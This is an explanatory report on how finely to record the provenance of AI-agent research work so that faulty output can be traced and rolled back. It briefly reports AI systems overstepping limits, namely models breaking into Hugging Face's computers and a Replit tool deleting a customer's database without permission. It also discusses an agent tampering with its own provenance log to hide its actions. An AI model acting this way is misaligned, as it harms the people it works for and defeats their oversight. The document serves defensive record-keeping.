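# How finely to record the provenance of AI research output, and what the record costs

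## What provenance records are for when AI research has to be discarded

Provenance, also called lineage, is the record of what went into a piece of work, who or what produced it, and when. Scientists have long kept such records by hand, in laboratory notebooks and the methods sections of papers. The task becomes larger and harder when AI agents do much of the research. An AI agent is a language model that carries out an assignment over many steps, running commands, editing files and calling other software. Agents write code, prepare data, run experiments and draft reports, and other agents build on the results, sometimes before any person has looked at them closely.

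A laboratory that works this way has to expect some of its early work to turn out bad. A scoring script may contain a bug that inflates every result computed with it. A batch of training data may hold errors that a later batch inherited. A model may have cut corners or acted outside its instructions, which can cast doubt on everything it produced. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI, for example, halted part of its training work after learning that its own models had broken into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Such a laboratory has a security problem first, but it may also have code and results from the same models, and it has to decide what to do with them.

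Good provenance records let a laboratory find the work that depends on a fault, remove it, and keep the rest. The simpler options are to recheck every item, which takes a lot of work, or to discard everything produced since the fault began, which also loses work the fault didn't affect. More detailed records let the laboratory separate affected work from unaffected work more precisely, but they take more resources to keep.

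### The volume of work to be reviewed

The argument against checking AI output item by item is that there is too much of it, and the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's own count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, stated that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Line count is still the relevant measure for planning a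 clean-up, because a reviewer has to read poor lines as well as good ones.

Research results are following the same path as code. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments. In 800 cumulative hours they closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that there were nine agents and that they shared findings through a common forum. Sharing findings this way can spread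 bad ideas as well as good ones, so a wrong finding posted early could mislead the other eight agents.

People cannot read all of this. Anthropic wrote in June that human review will become the bottleneck if reviewers fall behind the rate at which Claude generates code, and The Next Web says this has already happened at the company. Mint reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring systems analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A separate system reviews past activity and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These systems check for dangerous behaviour, so an honest mistake in a scoring script would probably go unflagged.

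When Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer over past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The tool has presumably improved since, but a laboratory where agents write most of the merged code should still plan on finding some bugs after the code is in use.

Outside the laboratories, the clearest measure is the traffic on GitHub, the largest host of shared code. Developers and agents save their work there as commits, which are sets of changes stored together in version control. In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, put the rate at 275 million commits a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* quotes the company as saying that monthly commits grew from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts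 pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* gives 7.38 billion for September, or about 1.7 billion a week.

The upward trend in these counts is more reliable than the counts themselves. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* describes the September figure as a sixfold rise in a year, which implies about 1.2 billion commits in September 2025, but Daigle had given 1 billion for all of 2025. GitHub must have counted different things each time, and that may also explain part of the jump between August and September.

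GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse 2026*, has figures that bear more directly on how fast bad work can spread. Agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes into a project) in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of the report. The share merged within two weeks reached 90 percent for pull requests with agent involvement, against about 86 percent for the others. Once a change is merged, everyone who works on the project starts from it. If a fault takes a month to surface, people will usually have had at least two weeks to build on it.

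### Terms

An *artifact* is anything a research programme produces and can reuse: code, data, results, notes, model weights, manuscripts. A *session* is one continuous run of one AI agent on one assignment. Each recorded step in a session is an *operation*, usually a tool call in which the agent asks for a file, runs a command or queries a database. In a finer record, the operations are system calls, which are requests a running program makes to the operating system. An artifact's *provenance* is what it was made from, which session and model made it, and when.

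These terms fit PROV-DM, a general model of provenance published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. PROV-DM is built from entities, activities and agents. Artifacts correspond to entities, sessions and operations to activities, and the AI model, or the person who launched it, to agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for language-model agents, draws on the same standard to describe an agent's run as a graph. The nodes are pieces of information and steps of execution, and each link is labelled with the kind of relation.

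In that survey, Wang and colleagues separate the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that influenced it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing, and a tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it. Someone verifying a claim needs a record of what supports it, but someone removing the effects of a bad artifact needs a record of everything it influenced, including influences that the finished work never mentions. The reference list in an agent's report is therefore a poor guide to what a faulty input may have affected.

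A *rollback* returns all or part of a research programme to a state free of the bad work. One way is to restore a *checkpoint*, a saved state from before the fault, and lose all later work. Another is to remove only the *affected set*, which is the bad work plus everything that depends on it, directly or through other work. Selective removal can leave affected work in place (*missed contamination*) or remove sound work (*needless loss*). A laboratory with poor records does not know which work depends on which, so it can lower the risk of missed contamination only by discarding more work and risking more needless loss.

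*Quarantine* means keeping suspect artifacts for study while barring their use. It is often the right first step, because researchers tend to suspect a fault before they can prove it. A laboratory that deletes suspect artifacts immediately destroys the evidence of how the fault arose, and cannot restore any that later turn out to be sound. Quarantine still needs provenance, as deletion does, because the laboratory has to know which artifacts are suspect before it can bar their use.

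### Three levels of detail

Laboratories can record lineage by commit, by file or by operation. *Commit-level lineage* links each saved set of changes in version control to an author or session. *File-level lineage* lists the file versions that each session or step read and wrote. *Operation-level lineage* lists every operation with its inputs and outputs.

In an invented example, an agent opens a shared script called helper.py, uses one of its functions to compute an average accuracy of 0.71 from a data file, writes that number into a results note and commits the note. The three kinds of record would hold roughly the following.

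| Level | Entry for the event |
|---|---|
| Commit | Session 212, model M, 14:20: commit c81 adds results.md |
| File | Session 212, model M, 14:02 to 14:20: read helper.py (version 7) and data.csv (version 3); wrote results.md (version 1) |
| Operation | Session 212, model M. 14:02: opened helper.py version 7, text returned. 14:09: ran a command applying the averaging function in helper.py to data.csv version 3, output 0.71. 14:15: wrote results.md version 1, containing 0.71. 14:20: saved commit c81 |

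Suppose the averaging function in helper.py is wrong. The commit record shows who wrote the note and when, but doesn't link the note to helper.py. The file was in the project at the time, but so were all the project's other files, so its presence doesn't show that the note depended on it. The file record shows that the session read the faulty version, but not whether it ran the function. The operation record shows whether it did, because it contains the command and the resulting number.

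A finer record has more entries, but it does not always include everything in a coarser one or more of the information that a discard requires. A laboratory may well keep records at more than one level. A commit holds the exact text of a change and often a message explaining it, while a plain log of reads and writes contains neither. System calls can reveal file accesses that are missing from tool calls. If helper.py loads a settings file, the agent's command need not mention that file, but the operating system still receives a request to open it. However, the same system calls show only that a program opened helper.py, not which function it then used.

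A complete history of commits is not always enough to repair a project automatically, as a fault at GitHub shows. On 23 April 2026 the company's merge queue, a service that combines approved changes in order, began to produce incorrect results for one merge method. When it handled several pull requests as a group, later merges undid the changes from earlier ones. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. The version control system had kept every commit, so no data was lost, but the main branches of the affected projects were in the wrong state and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically. The company's post doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that developers had kept working from the wrong state, and a repair program could not identify which of their later changes relied on it.

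Finer records require more storage, time and researcher effort. The laboratory has to store logs, transcripts, and old file versions that it would otherwise delete. The agent or its program has to wait while the software records an operation. Researchers have to set up the recording, keep their work inside the tools it covers, and label whatever the software cannot capture by itself. The laboratory bears these burdens every day but benefits only when it has to discard research, so whether finer records are worthwhile depends largely on how often that happens and how much work is at stake.

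### A running example

The levels are easier to compare using a single research programme with fixed numbers. The programme below and the fault in it are invented.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 |
| Duration | 30 days |
| Sessions | one per agent per day |
| Tool calls per session | 400 |
| File versions per session | 60 |
| Commits per session | 8 |
| Transcript per session | 5 MB |
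| Day of the fault | day 10 |
| Later sessions that read the faulty file | 50 |
| Of these, sessions that use the faulty function | 10 |

The transcript is the full text of a session, with the agent's messages, its tool calls and their output. These sizes are modest by current standards. The whole programme runs 30,000 sessions in a month, and Anthropic had about that many agents at work at a single moment in August 2026. The 400 tool calls are not many either. Mint reports a billion decisions for that month. If those 30,000 agents made all of them, each made about a thousand a day, though Anthropic may count something smaller than a tool call as a decision.

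On day 10, one session writes a shared scoring script that other agents use to grade their experimental results. Only one function in the script is faulty. Over the following days, 50 sessions read the file, but only ten of them call the faulty function and use its scores in their own work.

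## What a rollback needs the record to contain

How detailed a laboratory's records need to be depends on what it wants to remove. Gaps in the record are worse than a lack of detail. A laboratory can make up for a coarse record by discarding more than it needs to, but it cannot follow a dependency that nobody recorded.

### Finding the affected set

One can treat a provenance record as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes are versions of artifacts, such as version 7 of helper.py. The others are steps, which can be whole sessions or single operations. An arrow runs from each version to every step that read it, and from each step to every version it wrote. Each version needs its own node, because a session that read a file before someone broke it does not depend on the fault.

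Let *B* be the set of bad nodes. The affected set is then

*A*(*B*) = *B* ∪ {*v* : a path of arrows leads from some node in *B* to *v*}.

A computer can find the work downstream of the bad nodes by marking everything they point to, then everything those nodes point to, until nothing new turns up. If *T* is the truly affected work and *R* is the work the laboratory removes, missed contamination is the work in *T* but not in *R*, and needless loss is the work in *R* but not in *T*.

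*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of this kind to repair the stored memories of AI agents. If the record shows which step produced a faulty memory, the search starts from that step, so it also catches anything else the step wrote. For the scoring script, the search should likewise start from the session that wrote it, because the agent may have repeated its mistake in another file. The search follows only recorded dependencies, because a step that came after the fault may have nothing to do with it.

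A path shows only that one artifact may depend on another. An early version of the Open Provenance Model, a forerunner of the PROV standard, had a rule that if a process used one artifact and generated another, the second derived from the first. Moreau (2009) explains in *WasDerivedFrom Cannot be Inferred* that the rule was incorrect, and the next version of the model said only that the second artifact "may have been" derived from the first. Even so, according to *Validation and Inference of Schema-Level Workflow Data-Dependency Annotations* (2018), most approaches in scientific workflow software assume that all of a step's outputs depend on all of its inputs, which produces false positives in the lineage. Each false positive can lead a rollback to discard an artifact needlessly. An artifact may also have enough independent support to survive the loss of one of its sources.

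### Why gaps are worse than coarseness

There are two ways to simplify a detailed record: combining nodes and leaving out arrows. They have opposite effects on the affected set.

*An Analytical Survey of Provenance Sanitization* (Cheney and Perera, 2014) reviews methods for hiding sensitive parts of a provenance graph. The simplest is a quotient, which divides the nodes into groups and replaces each group with a single node. An arrow joins two groups wherever an arrow joined any of their members. For example, all the operations in a session might become one node, or all the sessions in a day might.

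Combining nodes in this way keeps every path. Each arrow on a path from a bad node to an affected one either disappears inside a group or becomes an arrow between two groups. The bad node's group therefore still leads to the affected node's group, unless they are the same group. A laboratory that discards the bad node's group and every group reachable from it will discard everything that is truly affected, so missed contamination is zero.

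However, combining nodes can also create false paths. Suppose an agent writes a data-cleaning tool in the morning and reads the faulty scoring script in the afternoon. In a record of individual operations, no path leads from the script to the tool. Combining the day's operations into a single session node creates a path from the script through the session to the tool, so the tool appears to be affected. *Labeling Workflow Views with Fine-Grained Dependencies* (2012) describes the same effect in workflow software, where a view that adds false dependencies can change whether one item appears to lead to another.

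Leaving an arrow out of the record never adds anything to the computed affected set, but it removes whatever the search could reach only through that arrow. Cheney and Perera give the example of a system that hides a data channel between two tasks by deleting it, after which the record can no longer fully account for the output. Laboratories that redact their records for secrecy run the same risk. *Automatic vs Manual Provenance Abstractions* (2016) observes that simplifying records for security often compromises completeness, whereas simplifying workflow records usually preserves it.

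One remedy in Cheney and Perera's survey is a substitute arrow that joins the two ends of a hidden chain without revealing the middle. A laboratory could add similar arrows for steps its tools don't record. If an agent ran a program and nobody logged which files the program opened, the record could include an arrow from every file the program had permission to open. These arrows would include all the true ones, though most would be false.

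Small gaps in the record matter more as chains of work get longer. Suppose a record captures 98 percent of reads and misses the rest at random. In the running example, it would miss, on average, one of the 50 sessions that read the scoring script, along with everything built on that session's work. If a single path of five reads connects a result to the fault, the chance that the record holds all five is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. Recording the other sessions in more detail would not help find the missing one. Public benchmarks offer little guidance on how complete a given system's records are. In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the whole provenance chain.

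The memory-repair experiments by Wang and colleagues show that a clean-up that does not follow dependencies can leave faulty records in place or delete sound ones. The researchers planted faults in 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. Clearing the agent's whole memory removed every record, faulty or sound. Deleting only the records that the agent had retrieved removed 88 percent of the faulty ones and kept 79 percent of the sound ones. The graph-based method removed all the faulty records and kept all the sound ones. It had a large advantage over a real laboratory, though, because the researchers told it which records were faulty and the agents' software recorded the dependencies it needed. Taser and Retro, which repair computers after a break-in, allow a comparison of the same two errors in operating-system records.

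A coarse record avoids missed contamination only if it covers every dependency. A plain list of commits does not, because it omits reads. The laboratory also has to identify the bad work correctly. If it wrongly dates the scoring fault to day 12 and restores the state from the end of day 11, it restores the faulty script too. Finally, the laboratory has to be willing to discard each group whole. If the affected set includes most of a month's research, managers will want to make exceptions, and any exception based on a guess could leave bad work in place.

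### The least record for each aim

The counts below are for a case in which the laboratory discovers the scoring fault at the end of day 30 and no session has read anything written by the 50 sessions that read the script. In a real programme, some sessions probably would have. If each of the 50 had two readers of its own, the affected set would grow from 51 sessions to 151.

| Aim | Least record | Sessions removed in the example |
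|---|---|---|
| Return everything to a date | Time of each change, and a checkpoint from before the fault | 21,000 |
| Remove everything one model produced | A model label on every artifact version | 6,000 |
| Remove one model's output and its dependents | Model labels, and complete reads and writes | At least 6,040 |
| Remove one session and its dependents | Complete reads and writes, including across sessions | 51 |
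| Keep the sound parts of dependent sessions | Every operation with its inputs and outputs | None in full, 11 in part |

**Returning everything to a date.** The laboratory needs time stamps to establish that the script first appeared on day 10, and a checkpoint from the end of day 9. Returning to that checkpoint discards 21 days of work by 1,000 agents, or 21,000 sessions. Only 11 of those sessions contain affected work (the one that wrote the script and the ten that used the faulty function), so the other 20,989 are lost needlessly. This method treats everything after the checkpoint as one node in the graph, so the laboratory does not need to know who read what. With weekly checkpoints, the latest clean one would date from day 7, and the laboratory would lose 23,000 sessions.

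**Removing one model's output.** Suppose the laboratory no longer trusts one of its models, and 200 of the 1,000 agents ran on it, including the agent that wrote the scoring script. Labels are enough to find those 200 agents' 6,000 sessions, provided that the labels include the exact model version and stay with an artifact when someone copies or renames it.

Labels do not show who used the model's output. If the 50 sessions that read the script are spread evenly across the agents, 40 of them ran on other models. Removing sessions by label would leave those 40 in place, including eight with wrong scores. To find them, the laboratory also needs a record of which sessions read which output. It would then remove at least 6,040 sessions, and probably many more, because other agents will also have read output from the model's other sessions. If the model wrote code that every agent uses, nearly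 all 30,000 sessions could be affected.

To remove one session and its dependents, the laboratory needs a complete list of what every session read and wrote. A log of the faulty session alone would show that it wrote the script, but not which sessions later read it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that tracks these dependencies across sessions. In its worked example, an agent stores a note from a confidential financial forecast in a memory service, and a session three days later retrieves the note while writing a report. NeuroTaint saves its dependency graph when a session ends and reloads it when the next one begins, so the report remains connected to the original note. Research agents may also share work through files, databases and forums, and the record has to cover all of these.

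The record also has to cover stored conclusions. One agent may note that a scoring method passed its checks, and another may rely on that note after the checks have turned out to be wrong. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) proposes saving each verdict with the reasons for it. This was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37 percent fewer verification calls in the main setting, but it worked only to the extent that the agent saving the verdict had recorded its reasons.

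If the record includes every read and write, the laboratory removes the session that wrote the script and the 50 that read it, 51 in total. Forty of them never used the faulty function, so removing them is unnecessary.

To keep the sound parts of dependent sessions, the laboratory has to know what happened inside each session. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (2012) presents a method that records database-style operations within the steps of a workflow as a graph. To test whether an output depends on an input, the user deletes the input from the graph, along with everything that cannot exist without it, and checks whether the output remains. In the paper's example, a calculated bid remains when one car's entry is deleted, but not when a different input is deleted.

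The same test would clear the 40 sessions that read the scoring script without calling the faulty function. In the other ten, the laboratory would remove the scores and whatever used them. If six of the 60 file versions in each of those ten sessions depend on the scores, the laboratory removes 60 versions plus the script. Removing all 51 sessions would have discarded 3,060 versions.

Clearing the 40 sessions carries some risk. The agents that opened the script had its text in their context, the material a language model works from, so one of them might have copied the faulty averaging method into its own code without calling the function. A strict record would include an arrow from the script's text to everything those agents did afterwards, which would bring much of the work in those 40 sessions back into the affected set. A laboratory that wants to keep that work has to search it for copied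 code or accept the risk.

### A state to return to

The laboratory also has to replace the work it removes, for example with the previous version of an overwritten file or the earlier contents of a database. The restored pieces have to be consistent with each other, so that a results table doesn't cite an experiment that is missing from the database.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) covers the same problem in groups of programs that exchange messages and sometimes crash. It defines a state as consistent if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. The most recent consistent set of checkpoints is called the recovery line.

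If each program saves checkpoints on its own schedule, the recovery line may lie far in the past. Brian Randell named this problem the domino effect in a 1975 paper on fault tolerance. Randell and Xu (2025) explain in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that a single error can cause several interacting processes to lose all ability to recover if they have not coordinated their recovery strategies.

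A rollback can spread from one agent to others even when there are only three. Agents A, B and C all start from a saved state at 09:00 and send one another messages all day. A saves a checkpoint at 12:00, B at 13:00 and C at 14:00. At 15:00 a researcher finds that C has been using a corrupted file since just after its checkpoint. When an agent returns to a time before it sent a message, the recipient has to return to a time before the message arrived.

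| Agent | Returns to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C | 14:00 | C began using the corrupted file after this time |
| B | 13:00 | B received a message from C at 14:10 |
| A | 12:00 | A received a message from B at 13:20 |
| C | 09:00 | C received a message from A at 12:30 |
| B | 09:00 | B received a message from C at 11:00 |
| A | 09:00 | A received a message from B at 10:00 |

All three agents lose the whole day, although the corrupted file was in use for less than an hour. A provenance graph gives a much smaller affected set. C's work since 14:00 and B's since 14:10 are suspect, but A's is sound because B sent A nothing after 14:10. A had to roll back only because B returned to 13:00, which undid a good message B had sent A at 13:20. If the laboratory had stored that message as an artifact, A could have kept the message and the work based on it.

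Elnozahy and colleagues describe a remedy of this kind, in which the system logs messages and other unpredictable events, then replays them from a checkpoint. Log-based recovery generally avoids the domino effect, but it has to capture every event that a program could not reproduce by itself. For an AI agent, that includes the model's replies, since the same prompt can produce different ones. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore restores past replies and tool results from a log instead of generating them again.

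The alternative is to coordinate the checkpoints. In the simplest version, a coordinator signals every program to stop, clear its pending messages and save its state, then lets them resume once every one has confirmed. This can cause long interruptions in a busy system. Coordination would be easier in the running example, because each agent runs one session a day. If the sessions finish by evening, the laboratory can save everything overnight while no agent is working, and the checkpoint from the end of day 9 is a consistent state for all 1,000 agents.

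Recovering from a research fault requires an older checkpoint than recovering from a crash. Elnozahy and colleagues assume that a failed program simply stops, so a system with coordinated checkpoints needs to keep only the latest one for each program. But a faulty script can go unnoticed for weeks. If the laboratory had kept only the latest nightly checkpoint, it would have overwritten its last clean state at the end of day 10.

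To resume an agent partway through its work, a laboratory has to restore the agent's context as well as its files. Otherwise the agent may rely on results that no longer exist. Zhuang and colleagues save the context and the workspace together each time the model makes a decision. In their test on 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each completed more when they could return to an earlier checkpoint than when they carried on from the current state or started again with notes on their earlier attempts. The agents were recovering from their own mistakes within a single task, which is much easier than restoring a programme in which many agents share work.

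### What no record can undo

A rollback cannot undo effects outside the laboratory's own systems. Elnozahy and colleagues cite a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace and does not reverse the effects of network requests or calls to outside services. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik, who gives a similar warning about bank transfers. The article also describes how a coding tool from the company Replit deleted a customer's database without permission in 2025. Checkpoints brought the data back because the damage had stayed within a system that Replit could restore.

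For a research laboratory, the outside effects include submitted papers, released models and results sent to partners. The laboratory can use provenance to identify what it has to retract and, if it logged the recipients, whom to tell. The standard precaution in distributed systems is to hold back output until the state that produced it is guaranteed to be recoverable. A laboratory could similarly hold back results for a few weeks, although some faults will take longer to surface.

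Model weights are also difficult to roll back, because deleting a faulty dataset does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Provenance can show which models are affected, but the laboratory then has to retrain them or try to change the finished weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that retraining a large model from scratch is often prohibitively expensive. The cheaper methods, known as unlearning, may only suppress what the model learned, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls verifying a true deletion a key challenge. The paper on relearning attacks cites 2024 work in which recovery rates exceeded 88 percent after further training on material related to what the model had supposedly forgotten.

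Exact removal is possible if the laboratory prepares for it before training. The system in *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) logs which examples went into each small batch. To remove some of them, it returns to a checkpoint from before they were used and repeats the later training without them. It reproduced weights exactly in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on single processors with fixed software. The method saves a lot of computation if the bad examples came late in training and close together, but very little if they are scattered. If 50 bad examples are spread at random through a training run, the first comes on average about 2 percent of the way in, so the laboratory has to repeat about 98 percent of the run.

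Tracing what people have learned is even harder. A researcher who saw inflated scores on day 15 may have abandoned a competing approach, and a log of file reads would not contain that decision. Restoring the files from day 9 does not change her mind or supply the results of experiments she never ran.

Making an agent forget is easier, since the laboratory can restore its earlier context, but forgetting everything may not be desirable. AgentRewind adds a summary of the abandoned attempt to the restored context, including hypotheses the agent has ruled out, so that the agent does not repeat its mistakes. However, if the agent ruled out a hypothesis because of faulty scores, the summary will preserve the wrong conclusion after the scores are removed. The laboratory should therefore record what each summary is based on, as it would for any other artifact.

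## Recording lineage by file

File-level lineage is the most direct way to list what every session read and wrote, since agents leave most of their work in files. Writes are fairly easy to record because they change something on disk. A recorder can easily miss reads, which change nothing, but they are needed to trace a fault to later sessions.

### Fingerprints and old versions

A file name is not enough to identify a version, because agents edit files without renaming them and copy them under new names. A file-level recorder therefore computes a hash of each version, a short code derived from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line note or a large dataset. Changing a single character changes the hash, so two files with the same hash almost certainly have the same contents.

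For each step, the recorder lists the path and fingerprint of every file version the step read or wrote. A search program can then build the dependency graph by matching fingerprints. If session 212 wrote a script and session 640 later read a file with the same fingerprint, session 640 probably depends on session 212, even if someone renamed the script in between. The record also needs paths and times, because two unrelated sessions can write identical files, such as empty ones.

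Nobody can turn a fingerprint back into a file, so the laboratory also has to store the old versions. DVC, an open-source tool for versioning data, keeps them in a cache where each file's fingerprint determines its location. According to the DVC documentation page *Internal Directories and Files*, files with the same contents share one stored copy, whatever their names. For each directory, DVC stores a small list of the files and their fingerprints. If one image in a directory of 1,000 changes, the cache gains one image and one new list. Git, the most widely used version control system, stores code in a similar way. The saving disappears with large single files, because changing one line of a 4 GB file adds another 4 GB to the cache.

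DVC users can exclude an output from the cache to save space, but DVC's *stage add* warns that they then have to manage its versions themselves. If they don't, the provenance record may identify the last clean version of a file even though the laboratory no longer has a copy to restore.

The choice of hash matters if a laboratory suspects deliberate tampering. DVC usually uses MD5, and researchers showed in 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. This is very unlikely to happen by accident, so MD5 is adequate for tracing ordinary bugs. SHA-256 is safer when the laboratory suspects the model that wrote the files.

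### Learning what a step read and wrote

A recorder can take file names from the agent's tool calls, compare a folder before and after a command, or rely on what the agent or a researcher declares. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source research assistant that uses all three. It runs on the researcher's own computer and adds a line to a plain-text log for each tool call. The line lists the tool and its inputs, the time, the run, the model, and the files the call read and wrote, with a SHA-256 fingerprint for each file. The assistant also labels every link between a step and a file as observed, inferred or declared.

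When an agent uses a tool to read, write or edit a file, the call names the file, so it is good evidence of both reads and writes. K-Dense BYOK labels a link recorded this way "observed".

A call that runs a command such as "python evaluate.py" names the script but not the files the script will open. K-Dense BYOK therefore compares the working folder before and after the command and records what changed. It labels these links "observed" too, or "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have caused the change.

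This comparison can show that evaluate.py produced a new table of scores, but not that it loaded the faulty scoring script, because loading the script does not change it. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that the log does not show what a command did internally. In the running example, suppose 30 of the 50 sessions opened the scoring script with the reading tool, while the other 20 only ran programs that loaded it. The log would connect the first 30 to the fault but miss the other 20 and everything built on their work. Those 20 could easily include some of the ten sessions that used the faulty function, because a program can run the function without the agent reading the script.

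A laboratory can reduce this gap without tracing system calls, which would record the reads directly. It can treat every file in the folder as a possible input to the command, though this creates many false links. It can also run each command in a separate folder containing only the files that the agent has declared as inputs. A program that tries to open another project file there will fail, and the agent will have to declare that file too.

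Declarations take little effort to record, but they are not guaranteed to be correct. If a link is supported only by the model's statement, K-Dense BYOK labels it declared and never upgrades it. DVC relies on declarations much more heavily. Its users describe a pipeline as a series of stages and list each stage's command, dependencies and outputs. DVC does not pass the listed files to the command, so the program opens whichever files its code specifies, listed or not. In an example from DVC's *How to Add Dependencies or Outputs*, a data-preparation stage listed its script as its only dependency, although it also needed a file of raw data.

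An omission of this kind can keep a correction from reaching the output. DVC marks a stage as outdated when one of its declared dependencies changes. If someone corrected faulty raw data before declaring it as a dependency, DVC would not mark the stage for rerunning. DVC could also return the old output, based on the faulty data, from its cache of earlier runs, because it identifies those runs by the exact contents of the declared dependencies and the text of the command, and neither would have changed.

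Data that a user adds to DVC outside a pipeline usually has no recorded inputs. The file that DVC creates to track the data lists dependencies only if the user imported the data from elsewhere. The laboratory can restore earlier versions of the data but cannot use DVC to find out what they were made from.

DVC's output declarations prevent some confusion about where a file came from. Two stages cannot declare the same output, so each declared output has one known source. By default, DVC also deletes a stage's old outputs before running its command, so a leftover file cannot be mistaken for a new result.

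### Protecting the log from the agent

K-Dense BYOK gives its agent no tool for writing to the provenance log, on the principle that a log the agent could write to would not be good evidence about the agent. The application watches the agent's actions and writes the log itself, adding new lines without changing earlier ones.

Unless the operating system blocks access, however, the agent could presumably change the log, because it can run commands with the same permissions as the researcher and the log is an ordinary text file in the project folder. Hash chaining, which the paper's title mentions, makes such changes easier to detect. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the next one. But an agent that rewrote the whole file could also recompute the chain. A laboratory worried about this should regularly copy the latest fingerprint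 to a machine its agents cannot reach.

### How the recorder's limits affect a discard

K-Dense BYOK limits how much it records for each step. When it reaches a limit, it marks the affected step or file, so the laboratory can at least tell where the record is incomplete.

| Limit | What K-Dense BYOK does beyond it | Effect on a later discard |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 files scanned per comparison | Marks the step as too large to compare fully | Some outputs may have no link to the step that wrote them |
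| 512 MB per fingerprinted file | Keeps the size and time stamp, and marks the file as not fingerprinted | The laboratory cannot match copies of the file or confirm that it has restored the right version |
| 200 file links per step | Drops the rest and reports how many | The search stops at the missing links |
| 4 KB of stored tool arguments per step | Keeps a shortened preview | The part of a command that named an input may be missing |

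Whether a folder exceeds the limit on scanned files depends partly on how many agents share it. Ten agents working at the rate in the running example would create at most 18,000 files in 30 days, just under the limit. Twelve would create up to 21,600. A project that starts with 50,000 images would exceed the limit from the beginning, and every command run on it could have unrecorded outputs.

The fingerprint limit excludes many of the artifacts that are most expensive to replace. A model with a billion parameters takes up about 2 GB at two bytes per parameter. The log can still link its weights to the step that wrote them, but if someone copies the weights to another folder under a new name, the laboratory cannot recognise the copy by its fingerprint.

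Dropped links can directly cause a laboratory to miss contaminated files. If a script splits a faulty dataset into 1,000 files, the log will hold at most 200 links and show that at least 800 were dropped, but not which files they led to. The laboratory then has to suspect every file the script could have written, or look for other evidence, such as time stamps.

The limit on stored arguments matters most for commands, because the text of a command is sometimes the only clue to what the command read. At 40 characters a line, the 4 KB limit allows about 100 lines. If an agent types a longer program directly into a command and runs it, there may be no full copy anywhere. If the agent had copied the faulty averaging method into the part that was cut off, a text search of the log would not find it.

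K-Dense BYOK also marks a step when its comparison fails or has no earlier state to compare with. These marks are useful only if the laboratory acts on them during a discard. A search program that only follows recorded links will treat an incomplete step like any other, so it should link each marked step to every file the step might have read or written.

The log also omits the versions of Python and other software libraries, and the random seeds that programs used, and K-Dense BYOK does not mark these omissions step by step. If the fault were in one release of a library instead of a shared script, a reader could not tell from the log which steps had used that release. Rerunning a step after a discard might also give a different result for reasons unrelated to the fault.

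Nobody has published a measurement of how many reads and writes the log misses in practice. Brueckner and colleagues, who all work for the company that makes K-Dense BYOK, compared it with two other research platforms on 20 tasks, but they scored the delivered files, not the provenance log.

The fingerprints also help after a repair. When a note cites a figure and someone later regenerates the figure, K-Dense BYOK flags the citation as older than the file's latest version. A researcher who has replaced a faulty chart can use these flags to find text that still describes the old one.

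### Storing the record with the data

A log kept in one folder is little help to someone who receives only a copy of the results file. *TRACEs* (Anderson, Lofstead and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting each dataset in a container, a single file that holds both the data and a record of how it was made. As soon as a task finishes, a small program on the same machine writes the record into the output. The record lists the identifiers of the container and its inputs, the command and its parameters, the software, and the time.

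The researchers tested TRACEs on a seven-stage workflow that looks for genetic variants in *E. coli* bacteria. Eight sets of sequencing data had each produced between 4 and 790 variants. The researchers followed the identifiers backwards and confirmed, without rerunning anything, that all eight analyses had used the same reference genome and software. That left differences in the sequencing data as the explanation. A laboratory could narrow down the source of a suspicious result in the same way.

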